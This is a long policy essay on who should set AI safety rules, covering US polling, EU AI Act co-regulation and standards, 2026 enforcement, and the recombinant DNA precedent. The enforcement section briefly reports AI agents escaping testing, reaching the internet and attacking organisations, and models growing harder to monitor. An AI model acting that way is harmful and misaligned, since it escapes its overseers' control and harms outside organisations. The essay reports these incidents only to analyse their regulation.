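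None of these questions shows who people want in charge. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want action from Congress or a scientific agency, or just more careful companies. "Slower" can also mean either a 60-day wait between models or a ten-year ban. The polls covered only Americans, so they leave out most of the people who would bear the risk.

A few pollsters have asked about responsibility directly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) report quite different answers.

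| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Bryson Gillette, September and October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific bodies lead, with tech companies fourth |
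| CBS News, September 2026 | Who should manage AI? | Companies and government together |

Much of the difference probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Fox did not list scientists, who did well when Bryson Gillette included them. Other polls show little trust in companies, so voters in the Fox poll who chose the industry may have liked the alternatives even less. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

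Independent rules attract more agreement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards, in a question that mentioned the standards might slow development. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 52 per cent of Americans want the federal government to take the lead. But AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 70 per cent of voters want states to keep some authority, at least until Congress passes rules.

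When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans what policy debates about AI should focus on, they gave 57 per cent of the attention to science and 42 per cent to the public's values. This is awkward for supporters of public control, because it suggests that many people want independent experts and regulators to protect them and are less keen to make the decisions themselves. Still, 42 per cent is a large share, and a developer that sets its own risk thresholds gives the public's values no formal weight.

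### Consultation for show

Some evidence supports the fear that organisations consult people and then ignore them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official guidance with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, surveyed 130 practitioners who develop AI commercially, and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders partly to give affected people more power over decisions. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave a similar reason. Most wanted to learn what users and customers needed.

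Companies rarely involved people who weren't customers. Although 28 per cent of practitioners said their system affected the general public, only 4 per cent had involved the public in developing it. Expecting a system to affect a group made no detectable difference to whether developers consulted that group. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes, after managers had decided what the system was for. One interviewee, who had warned of serious risks to vulnerable people, described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

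The sample was small and not random, and the interviewees were mostly men in Britain. The study covered AI developers in general, so it may not describe the frontier laboratories. But Kallina and colleagues had advertised for people to discuss stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted those who already cared about it, so ordinary practice may be worse than the study found.

Governments, too, can hold large consultations without giving up any power. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). At its opening, Guterres said most countries had had no say in the decisions that would shape their futures.

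Supporters of participation mostly accept this criticism and conclude that participation needs legal force. Kallina and colleagues suggest that the law require an impact assessment at the start of a project, including an account of how affected people helped choose its purpose. More simply, the organiser could promise in advance to adopt the result or explain publicly why not. Anthropic made no such promise for its 2023 exercise and kept one of the resulting principles.

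### Whether campaigners speak for the public

Organised groups choose their own members and causes. The Global Call for AI Red Lines invites signatures from people "of significant standing or achievement", which is nearly the opposite of choosing people by lot. Its signatories include Bengio, Russell, Yao and Hadfield, who all also signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

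Campaigners can also misread the people they speak for. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, wrote in April that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". But CBS News found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. Polling gives much stronger support to Public Citizen's claim that voters want regulation. In the Verasight poll, 89 per cent wanted companies to disclose safety test results, and the same share wanted independent reviews before powerful systems are deployed.

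A group can be useful without being representative. If a charity reports that a chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers, the report is useful as long as it is right, whoever the charity represents. Campaigns also give a voice to people whom the main developers can easily overlook. For example, Gambia Participates and the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication both signed the red lines call. Representation becomes essential when a group claims the right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. An elected legislature or a panel chosen by lot has a much better claim to that right than a charity or campaign does.

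### Whether ordinary people know enough

Many people know little about what AI can do. In the Bryson Gillette survey, just under half of adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and only 24 per cent scored highly on a quiz about current capabilities.

Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the public's caution, though. People who scored high on the quiz were more worried about the risks and more supportive of strict rules, while low scorers were the most likely to want technology companies to decide. The quiz may exaggerate this pattern, because it marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive people or resist being shut down, which favoured those who were already worried. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Familiarity with the technology doesn't always make people more cautious, since an unusually high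 52 per cent of people who work in AI favoured unrestricted development.

Deliberation is meant to give panel members the knowledge they lack, and they don't need to know how to test a model to say what they would give up for safety. A harder problem arises if the experts briefing them disagree about the facts. If one witness puts the chance of catastrophe near zero and another puts it at one in ten, 60 people chosen by lot can't work out in three weekends who is right. They could still decide what should happen while the experts disagree, such as whether the developer or the regulator should bear the burden of proof before a release. That choice depends mostly on how people weigh delay against the risk of catastrophe.

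## The case for writing rules jointly, and how Europe has tried it

A citizens' panel could decide that developers must prove a model safe before release, but it couldn't write the tests. Developers could write the tests, but they would gain from making them easy. Supporters of co-regulation propose that a law should set the duties, and that a process including companies, researchers and campaigners should fill in the detail while a regulator watches.

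The European Union has tried this twice under its AI Act. One process produced a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots and agents. The other is producing technical standards for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and education.

### Why joint authors might do better

Much of the theory comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite asked when regulators should punish and when they should persuade. They proposed a pyramid of increasingly severe measures. The regulator starts at the base with every company, trying to persuade it to obey. If the company resists, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the company cooperates.

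Most cases should end near the base, which saves money and keeps the goodwill of companies that meant to comply anyway. Persuasion works there because of the penalties above it. The steps in between matter because a regulator whose only serious penalty is closing a company will rarely dare to use it, and the company knows that.

Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to writing rules. A state can begin by letting an industry regulate itself. If the results are poor, it can move to what they called enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the company faces penalties for breaking them. The state issues detailed commands of its own only as a last step.

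A regulator who cooperates with companies may end up serving them. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a third party, such as a union or an environmental group, the rights to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to take the company to court if the regulator won't. The third party could then see if an official was going easy on a company. Europe's arrangements for AI grant these rights only in part.

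Abbott and Snidal found that no single kind of actor has everything effective regulation requires. They conclude that public bodies should steer private ones, an approach they call orchestration. A government can steer by giving orders, for example by making market access depend on meeting a private standard. It can also convene the parties, pay for the poorer ones to attend, or endorse the result.

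Supporters of joint drafting expect it to produce better rules because the participants know different things. A developer can say that a proposed test would take six months, an outside researcher can judge whether that estimate is right, and a campaigner can ask about a harm that neither had measured. Supporters also expect wider acceptance. A company that helped write a rule will find it awkward to call the rule unworkable, and critics may tolerate a rule they argued against if they had a fair chance to change it.

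Participants in joint drafting may settle on vague wording that each can read in its own way, and whoever can pay people to attend every meeting has an advantage. Joint drafting also seems to need the threat of imposed rules. Companies have more reason to agree on a demanding text if they expect officials to impose something worse should the talks fail. Political scientists call this bargaining in the shadow of hierarchy.

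### How the code of practice came about

The AI Act puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere. Developers of the most powerful models, generally those that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that these models could cause. Legislators left most of the detail of how to do this to a code of practice.

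Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising these models, to encourage and facilitate such a code. The office could invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing it up, while campaigners, academics and other companies could "support the process". So the unequal footing that campaigners later complained about came partly from the law itself. The article also contained the threat that the Commission could issue common rules instead if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate.

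In a July 2024 consultation paper, the European Commission (2024) said the first code should be ready nine months after the Act's entry into force that August. The consultation drew 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the drafting, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. (Corporate Europe Observatory is a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.)

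The Commission had independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, write the text and run four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but about three weeks before the Commission could have issued its own rules.

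The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Each developer writes a safety framework, sends it to the AI Office, tests its models against it, and reports serious incidents. This is close to enforced self-regulation, except that the AI Office does not formally approve the framework.

Each developer also sets its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, and has to justify them. So after almost a year of drafting with hundreds of participants, developers still make the most important value judgement, although officials can now challenge it.

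By early August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

### What a signature is worth

A company that declines to sign the code still has to meet the legal duties behind it. Signatories that keep to the code get "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", according to a Commission announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The AI Office can check signatories against the commitments they have made, while a company that hasn't signed, like Meta, has to explain its own method and persuade officials that it is adequate. The Commission can also take a company's commitments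 under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The AI Office seems to assess all providers against the code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. So the code, though voluntary, has some force even over companies that rejected it.

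The code may also be changing how officials read the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act, as passed in 2024, requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it. That requirement comes from the code, which allows some exceptions.

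### Who gained from the drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory objected early on that the AI Office had arranged "dedicated workshops with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs" for model providers, without the other participants. It returned to the complaint in April 2025 in a joint investigation with LobbyControl, a German campaign group. They concluded that the large developers had been given privileged access. Other participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

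Following one provision through the drafts is a better test of influence than looking at who had access. The list of risks that developers must always assess is a good choice, because many of the later duties depend on it.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | On the list | On the list | On the list |
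| Cyberattacks | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| Loss of control | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| Manipulation | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| Automated AI research | On the list | Off the list | Off the list |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list | Optional | No separate entry |

The final text also requires developers to look for further systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but the developers themselves decide whether any of these is serious enough to count. The text still lists automated AI research among the capabilities that can make a model dangerous. Removing it from the main list looks worse now than it did in 2025, because both Amodei's outline and the SAFE AI Act treat AI systems that build their successors as a central danger.

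Developers gained from the shorter list, because each entry means more tests and paperwork. Researchers who worry about catastrophes also did well, since weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control stayed on it. The clearest losers were groups that work on discrimination.

The drafts can't show whether lobbying caused this. The chairs had a legal reason to move discrimination off the list, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Meta also thought the code too strict to sign, which any claim that the companies captured it would have to explain.

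The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined whether the code leaves out things the Act requires, including on reporting energy consumption (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

### How a private standard gains legal force

The Act's other joint process concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. Companies' duties include managing the risks of these systems, using suitable data and allowing for human oversight. The Act leaves out much of the detail, as it does with the general-purpose rules.

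EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators state the essential requirements, and standards bodies write specifications for meeting them. A specification written at the Commission's request for this purpose is called a harmonised standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission explains how the system works for AI:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. It made its first AI request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and amended it in 2025.
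2. A joint committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts.
3. Interested parties can comment on a finished draft in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements it is supposed to cover.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

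Publishing the reference creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company can use another method, but according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, it must then show that its method meets the legal requirements. Following the standard therefore moves much of the burden of proof from the company to the regulator. Signing the code of practice does not give a company this presumption.

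The first harmonised standard for the Act covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Official Journal listed the standard on 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that companies that implement it can now rely on the presumption for Article 17, which covers quality management. The Commission had wanted the full set of standards in 2025. Legislators have since postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027.

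Standards of this kind used to cover things like how easily a toy catches fire, but now they also affect fundamental rights. Article 9 of the Act requires that the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions be "acceptable", and Corporate Europe Observatory asks how much bias that allows. Engineers can measure how often a hiring system rejects women and men with similar qualifications, but deciding how large a gap to tolerate is again a value judgement. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the Observatory that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system.

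The Commission's supervision has made a difference at least once. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could weigh a job applicant's rights against its own profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, and Europe wrote its own. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

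### Counting the experts on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources. It found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
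| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

On this count, corporations and consultancies together have 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four.

The group acknowledges that the list is incomplete, because the Commission had told it that more than 200 experts were involved. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act gain from advertising a seat on the committee, so the count may include too many of them, although the group sees no reason to suspect bias in who reported their membership.

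The Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. How far this contradicts the campaigners' count depends heavily on who counts as independent. If all 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample were counted as non-corporate, the non-corporate share would rise from 45 to 62 per cent, so both counts could describe much the same committee. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

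Counting participants is a poor way to measure influence. An officer in one national AI committee said about 20 people follow the work there and at most five write the standards. A multinational can also join the standards bodies of several countries and send an expert through each. One long-standing participant described people from seven countries who appeared to agree independently until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position agreed by the national body.

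EU law guarantees a place in standard-setting to organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can speak but not vote. The Commission grants ANEC, the consumer body, an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, and these sums have to cover standards for every kind of product.

Still, some of these groups have meaningful roles. Small Business Standards runs the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that they contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. The evidence so far supports the claim that large companies have the most influence, but not that they get whatever they want.

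### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal force behind closed doors. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and held in 2024 that the public interest required access to them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the committee's minutes and ensure a balanced membership.

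The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and reminded the Commission in the opening letter that the court requires "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it does monitor the work. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without voting or drafting. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards a year earlier and found several problems. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not law, because a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said stricter conflict-of-interest rules would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs.

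That last argument supports letting companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs the experts. The Commission also said it held no documents on their affiliations, since JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person. This weakens the Commission's assurance about balance. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation, but officials can't easily check those reports without knowing where the experts work.

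In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the reply had clarified the Commission's oversight but thought important issues about transparency remained. The court had ruled that people can see finished standards, but had not decided whether they can see the minutes or the list of participants.

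Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

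The decision clears the Commission of misconduct, but it doesn't settle whether the committee is balanced, and the Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to follow her suggestions. The European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC want a more basic change. Their *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for a system in which legislators delegate no lawmaking to standards bodies. Elected politicians would then have to settle questions such as acceptable bias themselves, in much more detail than they did in the AI Act.

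The Commission has proposed a milder reform that would make about 3,650 harmonised standards free to read, cut the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, and involve more researchers, campaigners and public authorities. Parliament and the member states still have to consider it. Free access would let people read the rules, but they would also need the experts' affiliations to know whose interests those experts represented.

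### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could only encourage companies to comply during the code's first year, but it gained the power to punish them on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes powers that closely resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
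|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demand documents and information | Yes |
| 2 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | None announced |
| 3 | Demand corrective measures, including withdrawal of the model | None announced |
| 4 | Impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more | None |

A developer with yearly sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. If only one breach in four led to such a fine, the expected cost would be €150 million per breach. Having a model withdrawn from the European market could cost the developer far more, so the steps near the top matter even if the Commission never reaches them.

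The AI Office took the first step in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that it sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor a model after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. This fits the theory, since companies already cooperating on training data did not receive a formal request about it.

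The summer's security breaches were then a harder case for the office. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 700 agents generated by two OpenAI models, according to ECO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* adds that Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

By early November the AI Office had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

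Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. These gaps are a serious weakness, because a pyramid of penalties deters only the breaches that a regulator can discover. The code has the same weakness, since most of the evidence under it comes from the developers.

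Safety organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament made this point in an open letter that Uuk describes. They want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to use the "full escalation ladder" if the answers are unsatisfactory.

The Commission has few people for this. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An Advisory Forum gives companies and campaigners a formal voice, and in November its members elected one co-chair from each side.

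Outsiders, such as campaign groups, can also report suspected breaches to the AI Office through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. But under the Act they can't prosecute the company if the office does nothing, so they lack the last right that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for third parties.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only asked questions. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that this had not changed. Proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

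The companies may have a legal defence, because the breaches happened during internal tests and the Act exempts some research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code may help the Commission, because both companies signed its safety chapter, under which developers assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and not just at release. The companies would have to argue that the law doesn't require something they had already promised to do.

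## Do scientists' own safety rules hold without law? The record in biology

The main views on who should set AI safety norms differ over values and over four questions of fact: whether experts' rules hold without law, whether scientific agreement influences governments, whether companies keep pledges that nobody enforces, and whether governments can lead. Biologists have written safety rules for their own experiments since the 1970s, so their record is the best evidence on the first question.

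### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter.

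In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy recombinant DNA. Their technique was so simple that it worried their colleagues. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also sought to involve the government from the start, by asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

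Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although nobody could punish one that didn't. This is good evidence that experts' rules can hold without law for a short time, in this case about seven months, though the pause covered only some experiments.

### What Asilomar decided and what it left out

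In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the participants' main principle, which was to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk. Its four levels of containment ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought that a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should not be done yet. They wanted precautions to be strict at first and to change as evidence came in.

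David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar meeting by setting aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. Governments had already dealt with weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force a month later. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out that states organised the treaty, whereas individual scientists organised Asilomar.

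The organisers also kept the guest list narrow. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative there and sent an open letter demanding public participation.

Few participants knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique three months earlier. Both men had signed the 1974 letter. The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in less than four days, but they left the disputes about money and public control for others to settle.

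### The NIH guidelines and who had to follow them

The Asilomar agreement soon weakened. Donald Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". Some communities were also threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. Fredrickson had an interest in showing that his agency needed to step in. He issued its guidelines that June, although he knew NIH might be sued for acting before it had published an environmental impact statement.

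The guidelines were not law, but NIH could withhold money from a researcher who ignored them. This was a serious threat because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded.

Private companies did not depend on NIH money, so the guidelines didn't bind them. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to obey. Johnson's account is more convincing because she wrote at the time, and her chronology shows that the Food and Drug Administration did not announce its intention to propose rules until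 December 1978.

In early 1977, during the race to make insulin, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines by using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria before destroying them. University administrators investigated only after rumours spread. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". These university scientists risked losing public funding, but that threat did not prevent a breach when nobody was checking.

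Boyer had meanwhile co-founded a company, Genentech. Under the guidelines, anyone who copied the natural human insulin gene needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Genentech avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial gene. The rules existed mainly because natural DNA might carry unknown hazards, and an artificial gene contained none of that DNA. So although critics could call this a loophole, the company had a commercial reason to choose what was probably the safer method.

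### Cambridge writes its own law

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA work at the second-highest level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often fought with the university, asked whether such work belonged in one of the most crowded cities in the country. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that in July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest containment levels.

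The council also set up a citizens' board to review the research. The city manager told the council in a letter that August that he had rejected the idea of mixing supporters and opponents with a few neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) lists clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders among the members. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

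The Cambridge City Council made almost all the recommendations law the next month. It banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The ordinance also required laboratories to write a safety manual and submit it for review. Some scientists resented the law. Baltimore complained to MIT that the law forbade research that NIH allowed.

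The citizens of Cambridge had no special training, but they reached a workable decision on a subject that had divided biologists. They had far more time than the citizens' panels on AI have had. They also had real power, because a city can regulate a building within its borders.

Companies came to value the law too. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge, despite the city's stricter rules than its neighbours', because, as one executive wrote, the battle there had already been fought. Biogen also helped the city restore the ordinance, which the council had repealed by accident. Its main demand was that the city not reconsider the permit every year. The Genetics Institute, a rival, first tried to set up in Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after residents objected.

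Scheffler counts 90 communities in the Boston area with such regulations by 2024, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Clear rules were part of the attraction, but the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. In California, however, firms tended to choose towns that did not interfere with them.

### Why Congress passed no law

A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all American research. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have set up a federal commission to license laboratories, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, describes a milder House bill that would have applied the NIH safety requirements to public and private research for two years. Time's *Doomsday* called a federal law "impending"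 that spring.

Scientists showed little interest in the legislation until February 1977, when NIH invited their leaders to read the proposed penalties. They then lobbied hard against the bills. Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules, a question that has also divided supporters of AI legislation. The main Senate and House bills both passed committee, but neither reached a floor vote. In 1980 another senator proposed only that private laboratories tell the government what they were doing, and Congress did not act on that either.

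### How the rules relaxed

The scientists who wrote the guidelines had overestimated some risks. Fredrickson admits that the drafters, mostly molecular biologists, should have consulted more experts on infectious disease, who could have told them how unlikely the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. Within six months the guidelines needed revision, but NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and the revised version took effect only in January 1979. The guidelines stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years, although supporters of guidelines often praise them for being more flexible than law.

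NIH relaxed the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted experiments with the weakened strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. In April 1981 Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, had proposed going further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17–3 for a plan that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee had some lay members by then, but most of the people best placed to judge the danger thought it was small and still wanted the rules to stay compulsory.

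No recombinant DNA experiment is known to have started an epidemic. This record is reassuring about the technique but is little evidence that self-regulation works, because the hazard turned out to be much smaller than the scientists had feared. A laboratory that broke the rules in 1977 was very unlikely to hurt anyone. If one breach could have killed thousands of people, a system that relied on rumours to uncover breaches would have been dangerously weak.

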